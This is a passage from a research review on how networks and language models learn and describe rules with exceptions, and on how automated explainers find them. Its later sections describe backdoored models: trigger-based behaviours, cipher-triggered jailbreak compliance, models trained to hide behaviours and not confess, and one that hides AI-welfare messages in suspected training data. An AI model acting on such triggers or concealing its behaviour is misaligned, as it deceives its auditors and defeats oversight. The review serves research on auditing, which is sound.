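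Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their own features, using 6,144 photographs. Cats had the label +1, dogs had −1, and 1,228 cars had +1 or −1 at random. After training each network, they refitted its output weights under a range of penalties. At the penalty that gave the fewest errors on new cats and dogs, a four-layer network still gave every car its training label, while a two-layer network got some cars wrong. The task was probably easier because cars look so unlike cats and dogs that a network could store their labels without moving the boundary between the two animals.

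### A clean rule inside a network with wrong outputs

The Rules-and-Facts equations predict a network's errors but don't describe what is inside a trained network. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) examines the inside of networks trained on modular addition, which here means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Liu and Lu trained the networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and replaced a share of the training answers with random wrong ones. At 80% noise, about 5,100 training answers were wrong and about 1,300 were right.

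Each hidden neuron in their main network has one weight for every possible first number, one for every possible second number and one for every possible answer. After training on correct data, each set looks like a wave when plotted against the numbers 0 to 112. Waves suit the task because they repeat. A wave that completes a whole number of cycles in 113 steps has the same height at 120 as at 7.

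Earlier researchers had worked out an exact solution for neurons that square their input. Such a neuron adds a wave for the first number, cos(u), to a wave for the second, cos(v). Squaring the sum produces the term

2 cos(u) cos(v) = cos(u + v) + cos(u − v)

in which cos(u + v) depends only on the sum of the two numbers. The neuron's output weights form a wave of the same frequency, whose phase (its starting point) is the sum of the two input phases. When many such neurons add their outputs, the correct answer gets the highest total.

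Liu and Lu's main networks used a different neuron, the ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. No exact solution is known for these networks, but Liu and Lu guessed that the rule would take a similar form. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights, kept that frequency in all three sets of weights, and deleted everything else. When 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on pairs it had never seen. The deleted part, run as its own network, could reproduce wrong training answers but performed poorly on new pairs.

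There is good evidence that training, rather than the filter, produced the rule. The filter forces every neuron's weights into waves, but it keeps the phases that training set. These phases approximately satisfied the relation that addition requires, and in networks trained on subtraction, they satisfied the corresponding relation for subtraction. The match became looser as the noise increased.

The method depends on knowing in advance that the rule consists of waves. Liu and Lu also tried choosing which whole neurons to keep by a general measure of importance, which doesn't require that knowledge, but accuracy on new pairs improved much less. The rule was spread across many neurons that also helped to store wrong answers. The filter has so far been less effective on a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer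 raised accuracy on new pairs from 77% to 88% and cut the share of wrong training answers the network reproduced from 100% to 37%.

A researcher who explains a network by inspecting its parts could describe a mechanism correctly and still describe the outputs poorly. "It adds modulo 113" is true of a mechanism inside the network trained with 80% noise, but if that network had memorised all its wrong answers, it would be wrong on at least 40% of all possible pairs. If the researcher deleted everything except the waves, accuracy on new pairs would rise, which might wrongly be taken as confirmation of the description. Someone who saw only the outputs might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the network had never learned to add.

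Testing the complete network only on new inputs can miss errors it memorised in training. Before filtering, the Transformer was right on 77% of new pairs but returned the memorised wrong answer for every corrupted training pair.

### Exceptions learned from missing evidence

In all these experiments, the training data contain the exceptions, but children learn some exceptions in their language without anyone pointing them out. English speakers can turn most sentences with an object into the passive, but they reject "Five days was lasted by the vacation". They can't be rejecting it merely because they have never heard "lasted" used this way, since they accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", which most have probably never heard either. Telling impossible forms from merely unheard ones is a problem linguists call Baker's paradox.

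In *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, Leong and Linzen (2023) tested whether ordinary text contains enough evidence to learn such exceptions. They asked people to rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs, and measured how far the rating fell from active to passive. They then trained small language models, based on the 2019 model GPT-2, on 100 million words, roughly what an English speaker hears by adolescence. The drop in the models' sentence probabilities from active to passive correlated with the drop in human ratings at 0.71.

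Across all the verbs, the ratio of active to passive uses in the training text was only weakly correlated with the models' preferences, at 0.21. The verb "last" does fit the simple explanation that a verb sounds wrong in the passive if it is common in the active and almost absent from the passive. It appeared 5,666 times in the active and four times in the passive, and at least one of those four was a typing error ("It was fun while it was lasted").

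A correlation can't show what the models learned from, so Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, edited the training text and trained new models. For each of 12 pairs of verbs, they removed passive uses of one verb until its ratio of active to passive uses matched the other's. For example, they cut the passive uses of "drop" from 1,146 to 18 to match the ratio for "last". The passive of the edited verb became less acceptable to the models in all 12 pairs, but in 11 it remained more acceptable than the passive of the other verb. The models therefore learned the exceptions partly from the missing passives and partly from other evidence.

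Meaning also contributed. According to one theory, the passive suits verbs whose object undergoes some change, but a vacation that lasts five days doesn't change those days. Leong and Linzen changed the contexts in which verbs like "last" appeared to resemble those of verbs whose objects do change. They also added an invented verb that occurred only in active sentences, and varied its frequency and contexts. Frequency and meaning each affected how acceptable the passive became, with no sign that either effect depended on the other.

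Their models matched human ratings closely on their own sentences, with a correlation of 0.91 by verb. On another group's ratings of 475 verbs, the correlation was only 0.42, partly because those ratings were noisier. The models are tiny by current standards, which makes the result more informative about the text, because even a small model could extract much of the evidence from it.

### Does a network store an exception as a second rule?

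The coin-flip labels and the wrong sums have no pattern, so a network has to store each one separately. Most exceptions do have a pattern. A network that represents continents could learn the capital function's exception as a single adjustment for South America. That adjustment would also apply to South American countries missing from its training data.

One can test for this by leaving part of the exception region out of training. Suppose a network is trained to return "undefined" for ten South American countries, but Peru and Ecuador are left out. If it returns "undefined" for both, it has learned a second rule. If it returns Lima and Quito, it has probably memorised ten separate cases. The flower and insect tasks don't allow this test, because each has only two exceptional combinations and the participants trained on both.

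*The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) comes closer. Sabatelli trained networks on 256 points from the curve sin(2πx), for x between 0 and 1, with the section from 0.55 to 0.70 raised by 0.8. When tested on 2,000 evenly spaced points, the networks had learned to raise the whole section, including the points between the training examples. This is what we would expect if they had learned a second rule for that section, although a single unbroken interval is about the easiest exception region for a network to learn.

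The networks partly learned the exception, lost some of that learning, then recovered it. The average height of the raised section reached 0.65, fell to 0.43 while the rest of the curve kept improving, then climbed towards the correct 0.8. The dip was deeper when the exception was rarer in training. Its depth was about 0.5 when 2.5% of the training points were in the raised section, and almost zero at 40%. One of the four base curves that Sabatelli tried showed practically no dip. Still, a test partway through training could miss an exception that the network had partly learned earlier and would recover later.

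The invented verb gives similar evidence from language. The models were never trained on its passive, yet the passive's acceptability depended on whether the verb appeared in contexts like those of verbs that sound odd in the passive. That looks like a rule about a class of verbs, but verbs within a class can differ. "Matched" is much better in the passive than "resembled", although both fit the same active sentences. The models reproduced this difference too, so they seem to have combined a pattern with information about individual verbs.

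Storing an exception can also distort the rule. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, studied rankings in which A beats B, B beats C and so on, with one exception, such as E beating C. In their theory, the learner compares items by giving each a score, and adds a memorised response for each pair it trained on. The memorised response can store the exception, but the exception also changes the scores, so that those from C to E typically run in the wrong order. Cheng and Lippl found that language models fine-tuned on rankings made the kinds of mistakes the theory predicts. In the Rules-and-Facts model, a fact barely disturbs the rule because its input is almost unrelated to any other. But in these rankings, C and E also appear in other pairs, so an adjustment for one pair affects the rest.

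This limits what results on random labels can show about exceptions. The Rules-and-Facts equations apply best to exceptions that can only be listed, such as 12 countries chosen at random. They would overstate the capacity a network needs to store "except in South America". They also leave out how a network handles new cases within an exception region, because memory is scored in the model only on training examples and every new input follows the rule.

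Liu and Lu's separation by frequency may not carry over either. If the network had to answer 0 whenever the first number was below 10, this exception could produce strong frequencies of its own. A filter that kept one frequency per neuron might then remove the exception, or keep part of it as if it belonged to the rule. One of their side experiments shows that patterns in the errors matter. They built networks that always gave the same answer to a + b and b + a. These networks couldn't memorise all the random wrong answers, but could when both orders of a pair had the same wrong answer.

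Finding a clear rule in a network's weights still doesn't show that its outputs always follow that rule, since clean waves appeared alongside thousands of wrong outputs. An exception with a pattern may be even easier to overlook, because a network can store it with a smaller change to its weights than it would need for a long list of unrelated errors.

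## Can language models apply and state rules that have exceptions?

The networks in the previous section learned rules and exceptions only from examples, but a language model can also read them in words. For example, a user can tell the model that a function returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, then ask what it returns for Peru. The user can also show the model some of the function's outputs and have it work out the exception. Or the model's own behaviour may follow a rule with an exception it learned during training, and the user can ask the model to describe that behaviour. These are separate abilities, and there is much better evidence that models can apply exceptions than that they can state them.

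### Applying exceptions that someone has written down

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave language models a set of rules and a list of facts about a case, then asked for a yes-or-no decision. Each model usually decided each case three times, and the majority answer counted.

The 43 easier cases were about the English-language requirement for British citizenship, which an applicant can meet in several ways. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each answered all 43 correctly. GPT-5-nano, a much cheaper model, answered 21 correctly.

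A harder set used an invented law about spacecraft crews:

- Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

The third line is an exception to an exception, like Chile in the capital function, and the fourth is a separate exception to the first. Simpson and colleagues describe two ways models went wrong.

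In "exemption anchoring", a model determines that someone fails the main requirement and then discounts the exemptions. For example, a 59-year-old without a licence fails the main requirement and is too young for the age exemption, but is exempt because they have exactly 1,000 flight hours. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 called this person ineligible all three times. Simpson and colleagues think the models treated the flight-hours exemption as if it depended on age.

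In "exception chain collapse", a model loses track of which clauses cancel which. In one case, a 60-year-old with a licence and 999 hours applies for an orbital mission. The orbital clause cancels the age exemption, and the applicant is one hour short of the other exemption, so the main requirement applies, and they meet it. Opus 4.6 answered "ineligible" every time, while Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were always right. The scores depend only on the final decision, so matching an error to a pattern takes some interpretation.

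Another set of cases used a construction insurance policy with five levels of exception. The policy excludes damage that builders cause while reaching a defect, but covers it on projects worth at least £100 million. That cover doesn't extend to design defects unless the project is worth at least £500 million. Simpson and colleagues ran the tests in March 2026. In April, they repeated many of them and added 20 especially difficult insurance cases. A dash means they did not run the test.

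| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April | Difficult insurance cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68/68 | – | 56/58 | 74/74 | 19/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 68/68 | – | 74/74 | 18/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61/68 | 67/68 | – | 74/74 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62/68 | 60/68 | – | 72/74 | 19/20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51/68 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | – | 46/58 | 65/74 | – |

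By April, the strongest models made almost no mistakes on the original cases. All three models in the last column failed the same difficult case, approving a claim that should be rejected according to the answer key. GPT-5.4 got it right when set to reason before answering. The key could also be wrong, since the lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote it and no insurance specialist checked it.

The improvement in Opus 4.6 is odd, because the model's name and the prompt stayed the same. In March, Simpson and colleagues had rerun its seven failed cases ten times each, and it was wrong all 70 times, so luck probably doesn't explain the improvement. They attribute it to an unannounced update. A fault in their testing software could also be the cause, since an earlier version of the software cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and marked them wrong, which lowered that model's score on one set from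 64% to 27%.

In March, all the models' mistakes were refusals of people or claims that qualified under an exception. Simpson and colleagues tried to fix this with a prompt that told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but the model wrongly approved 20 applicants, including some with 499 flight hours. Its score dropped from 61 to 44 out of 68. They tested only one such prompt, so a better one might avoid the trade-off.

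Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in these failures. Their company, Aethis, is piloting a system in which a language model translates rules into code and a conventional program applies them. That program scored 100% throughout, which was guaranteed because the answer key consisted of the rules it was running.

### Applying exceptions from memory

Simpson and colleagues put the rules in the prompt, but *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) described a situation at work and left the model to recall the relevant professional rule. For instance, doctors must be open with patients, but British guidance lets them withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. The main test had 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. Twenty-four of these tested exceptions, including some where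 the exception's conditions were not met. Twelve models answered each scenario ten times.

On average, the models' actions scored 95.9% for agreement with the professional rules. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, a model followed the default even though an exception applied, and in 1.3% it invoked an exception that did not apply. Simpson and colleagues also found in March that missed exceptions were more common than wrongly invoked ones.

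Those two percentages come from few scenarios. Models scored 2.5 points lower on exceptions than on ordinary cases, but removing one of the ten templates behind the scenarios could widen the gap to 5.7 points or reverse it. Three of the tested models also did the marking, and no professional checked the scenarios.

A model can also choose the right action without having learned the exception. Only 46% of responses cited the correct professional framework, and the rate ranged from 26% to 77% across models. A model that withholds a diagnosis on the general principle of avoiding harm will match the medical exception in a clear case, but it may go wrong where the rule sets a specific threshold.

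In a second experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi varied how much was at stake while keeping each case on the same side of any threshold, so the correct action never changed. On medical honesty, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% when the stakes were high and 9% when they were low. It behaved as though the duty of candour had an exception for minor matters. On medical confidentiality, ten of the twelve models did worse when the stakes were high. Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30%, apparently because it treated a serious situation as grounds for disclosure before the threshold had been reached. The 1.3% figure includes none of these errors, because these scenarios tested only default rules.

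### Inferring exceptions from cases

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) studies organisations that apply the same published rule but have private records showing it is wrong for some of their own cases. The main tests used invented data about spacecraft components. The published rule accepts a component if its radiation tolerance exceeds the requirement by at least two levels and it can withstand the required cold. The required margin is one level lower for components with "flight heritage" (those that have flown before) and one level higher for one quality grade. Each manufacturer's components also had a hidden exception, which the learner had to infer from the records.

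A small neural network encoded the published rule exactly. In a pilot, O'Hare asked two language models to edit its weights to fit one manufacturer's records. Both edits fitted every record but dropped the term for flight heritage, which left 1,575 errors among the manufacturer's 124,416 possible components.

The edits fitted every record, so none of the recorded components can have been among those 1,575. The correct rule and the faulty one both matched the records perfectly, so checking against the records could not have told them apart. Records can easily miss the errors by accident, because flight heritage changes the decision only when a component's radiation margin is at one particular level. Thirty components drawn uniformly at random from the full set would miss all 1,575 errors about 68% of the time. Comparing the edit with the published rule would have revealed the problem, because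 the edit changed decisions without any basis in the records.

In another pilot, a language model proposed an exception in a simple formal language, and a program reported any records the proposal got wrong. The first proposal fitted all 30 records, so the process stopped. On the full set, that proposal made 2,517 errors, while the published rule made 2,394. O'Hare tested only one hidden exception, but the result shows that a proposal can fit every record it is checked against and still be worse than the published rule.

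O'Hare's own method used no language model. It searched a list of 127 permitted changes, such as tightening one limit by a given amount for one manufacturer's components. Because it could only add exceptions from this list, it could not delete the term for flight heritage. It proposed a change only if the changed rule decided more records correctly, by a margin that would rarely arise by chance. With 30 records per manufacturer, the method decided 96.6% of cases correctly, compared with 91.7% for the unchanged rule. Seven other learning methods scored 2.5 to 4.1 percentage points lower than O'Hare's.

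The comparison favours O'Hare's method, because he drew the hidden exceptions from the list the method searched. When the true exception made the rule more lenient, which the list did not allow, the method proposed nothing and did no better than the published rule. The method also found exceptions in noise. It proposed a change in 76% of trials in which O'Hare had shuffled the outcomes among the records, although he had set 10% as the acceptable limit. He points out that shuffling scatters failures among components that the rule accepts, so a stricter rule fits the shuffled records better.

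Language models did well at other parts of the task. Three models each converted 30 written test reports into table entries without a mistake, and O'Hare's search then recovered the planted exception from those entries. A frontier model given the records and the published rule directly decided 347 of 360 new cases correctly, and the network corrected by O'Hare's method decided 348 correctly. He ran this comparison on only one set of records.

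The frontier model could also write down the rules it had inferred, and these were right for 96.9% of all possible components. When O'Hare repeated a call with identical input, the model made the same decisions on the test cases but wrote a different rule. The two versions gave different results for 450 components, and the test cases included too few of these, if any, to show which version was better.

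### Stating a rule that the model itself follows

In O'Hare's test, the model had access to the records when it wrote the rule. Describing behaviour that comes from a model's own weights is harder.

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested whether models can state the simple rules they apply, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a narrow task) until it could sort five-word strings by ten such rules with over 90% accuracy, even on deliberately tricky strings. When they asked it to state the rules, it got none right in 200 attempts. Training it on correct explanations of other rules helped with only three of the ten. GPT-4, given labelled examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning, correctly stated about 72% of the rules from the three kinds it applied best.

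These models are now old, but the study also raised a problem with grading such statements. Suppose a model follows the rule "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where the second word is made up, but states the rule as "contains 'lizard'". The statement will look correct unless someone tests a string containing "zyrpluk". Sherburn and colleagues tried 15 kinds of tricky input, such as misspellings and translations, but they acknowledge that no such test can exclude a rule like this.

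More recent work trains models to give these descriptions. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a language model, giving each a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. The correct descriptions often included a condition, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". They hoped the adapter would also work on models whose behaviour nobody knew.

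On a set of 56 models trained to hide a concerning behaviour, an automated investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool.

The adapter did worse at reporting conditions. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that refused harmful requests in plain English but complied when the request was in a cipher. A program condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses about each model. In 58% of attempts, at least one guess identified the loss of refusals, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. These models refuse by default, and requests in the cipher are the exception. The adapter reported the exceptional behavior but not the condition that triggers it. An auditor who checked the report by making harmful requests in plain English would see the model refuse, and might dismiss a true finding.

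Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the cipher was missing because its name appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning, so the models never learned to produce that name. If so, the problem could be common, because exceptions usually depend on a feature of the input.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a separate adapter for each model. They find the direction in the model's activations that distinguishes its fine-tuning prompts from ordinary ones, and train the adapter to keep activations close to that direction while the model answers general questions about itself. They tested seven hidden behaviours and a control model without one. For an average of 66% of questions, at least one of five answers described the target behaviour, compared with 39% for the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues. Confident descriptions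 of the wrong behaviour were still common, making up 29% of all answers, compared with 59% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter.

These scores show little about whether models can report the conditions on their behaviour, because a report could count as correct without mentioning a condition. One model answered in French only when the prompt contained a rare marker, but the target description was "I switch to writing my responses in French rather than English". Another gave dangerous advice when the prompt mentioned the sea, and its target description was "I give harmful, dangerous or unethical advice". Both descriptions omit the condition and are false of most of the model's answers. Kutsyk and Zieliński also cite earlier work in which models were much less aware of their own behaviour when it depended on a narrow trigger.

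*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tested directly whether models could state the condition, using models with five kinds of implanted behaviour, each set off by a trigger phrase. At first the models could almost never name the trigger, and ordinary fine-tuning barely helped, with scores of at most 0.008 out of 1. After reinforcement learning that rewarded them for proposing triggers that produced the behaviour, scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00.

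Models can learn to state a condition, but training them to describe behaviour does not reliably teach them to do so. The reinforcement learning also makes the result harder to interpret, because it let the models try many phrases and rewarded those that worked. A model could have found its trigger by trial and error and then learned to repeat it. The model trained to write insecure code often proposed phrases that were not the implanted trigger but had the same effect. Those phrases look more like the results of a search than a memory of training, though they are still useful to an auditor.

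### Access to the mechanism or a good guess

A model can produce a correct self-description in several ways. GPT-4 could see the labelled examples when it stated its rules, so it could have worked the rules out from them as a person would. Sherburn and colleagues note that a correct statement might also be just the most likely continuation of the text, whatever process produced the model's classifications.

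One test is whether a model can explain itself better than another model can explain it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B", and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer, and to what. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data to predict these results. Qwen3-8B's predictions were exactly right 83% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B's 58%. Without training, Qwen3-8B's were right 9% of the time.

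This is good evidence that a model has an advantage in predicting itself, but the advantage need not come from insight into its own mechanism. To predict what it would answer without the hint, Qwen3-8B could answer the question as if the hint were not there, whereas Llama-3.1-8B would have to guess how a different model would answer.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They inserted latents from Llama-3.1-8B directly into various models and asked each model to describe the inputs that activate those latents. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of Llama, scored 77. The scores seem to depend on how similar a model's activations are to those of the model under study, and a close relative's activations are similar too.

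A model that correctly predicts its outputs for individual inputs may still be unable to say where its behaviour changes. For example, a model that behaves like the capital function could correctly predict that it will return "undefined" for Peru just by working out its answer for Peru. To state the exception, it would have to do this for many countries and notice the pattern, or have some access to the condition itself.

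Kutsyk and Zieliński tested whether their reports reflect what a model has learned or just repeat its training data. They took five snapshots of the French-switching model during training and made an adapter for each. At most 8% of questions produced a correct report before the model had properly learned to switch, and more than 50% did afterward. All five adapters drew on the same training data, so the data alone can't explain the increase. But the target was still only the switch to French, so the experiment does not show whether the reports also tracked the marker that caused it.

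An arbitrary condition, such as a random string of characters, would make a stronger test. Someone who knows nothing about the capital function's code might guess that it returns capitals, and with a few tries might guess that it fails in South America, but would have almost no chance of guessing a random string. If a model could name such a string without having seen it in the prompt or tried out candidates, it probably didn't get there by luck. None of these studies has quite run this test. *From Poisoned to Aware* comes closest, but its models had many chances to test their guesses.

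Li and colleagues advise checking self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. This is fairly easy when a self-description includes the condition that triggers the behaviour, because an auditor can compare the model's responses to prompts with and without the trigger. If the self-description includes only the behaviour, the auditor has to search for the condition by trying different prompts and observing the responses.

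## How well do automated explainers find exceptions planted in test functions?

An automated explainer is a program, usually built around a language model, that writes descriptions of how another system behaves. To test whether an explainer finds exceptions, researchers build an exception into a function, or train one into a model, and check whether the explainer finds it. They plant exceptions because an auditor searching a real network has no list of its exceptions to check against. If the auditor finds none, the network may have none, or the auditor may have missed them all.

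### Functions with known exceptions

The capital function comes from FIND, a benchmark of 2,275 functions by Schwettmann and colleagues. Of these, 1,000 take numbers, 1,000 rearrange or replace letters in a string, 200 score how closely a word relates to a concept such as road transport, and 75 look up facts. An explainer can run a function on inputs of its choice but cannot see the code. Only the numeric and factual functions have planted exceptions.

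About 15% of the basic numeric functions have a corrupted interval, where the outputs are random. The interval is either unbounded on one side or finite, with a length between 5 and 20. Explainers test inputs from −128 to 128, so a finite interval covers between 2% and 8% of the range. The random values cluster tightly around the function's average, which makes some exceptions much easier to see than others. A flat stretch at the average height usually stands out on a steep line, but corruption would be almost invisible on a function that always returns 5, because its average is also 5.

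In some functions, the random values instead fill everything outside the interval. If the interval is finite, the original formula holds on at most 8% of the range, so it would make more sense to call the formula the exception.

The 75 factual functions come from 25 relations, such as the capital of a country or the composer of an opera. Each relation has a plain version and two versions that return "undefined" on part of the domain. Some of these regions are small, such as names that begin with T, but others are large, although Schwettmann and colleagues call them small. One function returns the country a head of state led unless that person was a man, so it returns "undefined" for most heads of state in history. Another returns an animal's habitat unless the animal lives on land.

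The factual functions use Vicuna-13B, a language model from 2023, instead of ordinary code to produce their outputs. For each function, Schwettmann and colleagues wrote the relation and any exception into a prompt for Vicuna. Vicuna answered correctly for 91% of inputs on average, so explainers also had to deal with errors that nobody had planted.

### Results from 2023

Schwettmann and colleagues compared three ways of using a language model to explain a function. In the first, the model was given the function's outputs for ten fixed inputs, two relevant to the function and eight not, and wrote a description. In the second, the model worked as an agent, choosing its own inputs, revising its hypothesis based on the outputs, and deciding when to stop and write a description. In the third, the agent started with the ten fixed inputs and could then test more.

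To score the description of a factual function, a separate model used it to pick out a genuine example of the function's behaviour from three candidates, and repeated this for ten sets of candidates. Guessing would score 0.33. The explainers' scores on factual functions were:

| Explainer's model | Fixed examples | Agent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
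| Llama-2-70b | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The Llama-2 agents often made up a function's outputs without running it. The best agent, based on GPT-4, failed to adequately describe 48% of FIND's functions. That figure covers every type of function, so it is weak evidence of how well the agent finds exceptions.

Schwettmann and colleagues report in their appendix that in "almost all cases" the explainer missed the exception in a factual function and wrote nearly the same description as for the plain version. Two-thirds of the factual functions had an exception, so GPT-4's score of 0.78 must have come almost entirely from describing defaults. It even scored slightly higher on functions with exceptions than on plain ones, which was possible because only two of the ten questions about each function concerned the exception region. The improvement to 0.92 probably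 also came from better descriptions of the defaults.

They also had GPT-4 compare descriptions directly. It rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same description with "except in South America" added, so this method would not have revealed the omissions either.

### Why the agent missed exceptions

Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that language models describe a function's global behaviour but miss local details, and they think the main cause is limited sampling. The GPT-4 agent averaged about four rounds of tests per function, and agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". An explainer with fixed examples was even less likely to find an exception. It had two relevant inputs for the capital function, and if these were random countries, there was an 88% chance that neither was in South America.

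Limited sampling probably doesn't fully explain the misses. If the agent missed almost all 50 exceptions, it must have missed some of the large ones, where a few relevant inputs should have been enough to produce a failure. The output may also have been misleading. The capital function returns "undefined" for Peru, but factual functions also return "undefined" for irrelevant inputs such as "banana". An agent that saw this result for Peru might have thought that the function didn't recognise the name, or that Vicuna had made a mistake. To find the pattern, it would have had to try Chile or Bolivia next.

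The agent missed these exceptions despite a hint. In the prompt for factual functions, Schwettmann and colleagues warned that some inputs might not behave as expected, and asked the agent to describe any such part of the domain. In the prompt for numeric functions, they mentioned that there might be an odd interval, but they also asked for a simple description that "explains most of the function behavior", which an agent could provide while ignoring the interval. People who study real networks have no such hint, so the same agent may do worse in practice.

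A hint can also lead an agent to report an exception that isn't there. One numeric function in the paper falls smoothly from 9.7 to 0.7, with almost all of the drop between x = 3 and x = 9, and has no corrupted interval. The agent tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got outputs of 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then reported unexpected behaviour between −6 and 0, where the function is almost flat. The outputs it already had contradicted its description, so it didn't need more tests.

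There appear to be no published results for any newer model on FIND's corrupted functions. Current models would probably find more of the exceptions than the GPT-4 of 2023 did, because they are far more capable and can easily run hundreds of tests.

### Using experts' explanations as the answer key

Researchers can also test explainers without planting exceptions, by using real networks that human experts have already explained. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this with six published circuits in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that could run experiments on each component, and had GPT-5 judge whether the agent's descriptions matched the experts'. The agent was competitive with the experts, though its descriptions usually didn't match theirs perfectly. It did about as well as a simpler system that wrote descriptions from a fixed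 set of results.

Some of the disagreements were the experts' fault. In published work, they had described one attention head, a part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text, as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The experts had studied the head on one narrow type of sentence, so their description may be more accurate there, but the agent's experiments didn't show the pattern consistently either. In another circuit, several heads that experts had labelled as fetching the correct object did not reliably do so.

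Scoring an agent against the experts' descriptions could penalize it for reporting these failures and would reward it for repeating the experts' omissions. The descriptions can't be used to count the exceptions an agent misses, because nobody knows how many the experts missed.

The agent's instructions may also have encouraged it to leave exceptions out. Haklay and colleagues told it several times that its final hypothesis must explain the majority of the prompts. They also asked it to address significant exceptions, but this was one item in a long list of requirements.

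Another problem with published answers is that models may remember them. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the best-known of the six circuits, it listed the components and their functions without running any experiments. It had not mentioned recognising the circuit while analysing it, and its descriptions mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so the memorisation would have been easy to miss.

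To find out how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled versions of the same results. Its accuracy barely changed until the shuffled part made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. Shuffling would not have affected an agent that only recited the paper, so this agent did use its experimental results. Its accuracy at lower noise levels could have come from memory or from a real pattern that was still visible through the noise.

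Memorisation could also affect a new run on FIND. Schwettmann and colleagues list all 50 factual exceptions in their paper and use the capital function as one of their main examples, so a current model may have seen these during training. A fair test would need new exceptions, which would be easy to make by writing a different condition into the prompt that defines the function.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reduced the risk of memorisation by using 84 small transformers built to implement known programs, such as counting and sorting, and by leaving out the best-known circuit. The agent worked out the overall task in 83% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% with GPT-5.4. Its descriptions of individual components were weaker, scoring 0.46 to 0.59 out of 1.

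The agent's initial hypotheses usually fitted its observations. It failed more often when testing them, because its test plans were incomplete or its code didn't run. With GPT-5.4, only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. These failures could matter a great deal for finding exceptions, because a hypothesis that leaves one out may fit every early observation. But Khan and colleagues did not score exceptions separately. Neither these results nor *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests newer models as agents that study latents, fill the gap left by FIND.

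### Behaviours planted in whole models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in complete language models. They trained each of 14 behaviours into four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on the resulting 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others are closer to the exceptions discussed here because they appear only under a certain condition. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and treats everyone else normally. Another inserts hidden messages about AI welfare into its output only when the context suggests that it is generating training data.

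The four versions differ in how the model learned the behaviour and how it learned to conceal it. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The first showed the model only non-confessing answers, while the second also penalised confessions and worked better.

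The explainer was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and write its system prompt, which sets the model's general instructions. In most configurations, it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and a language model decided whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each model and each of 13 configurations, some of which gave these success rates:

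| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and bulk text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and bulk user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and bulk prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
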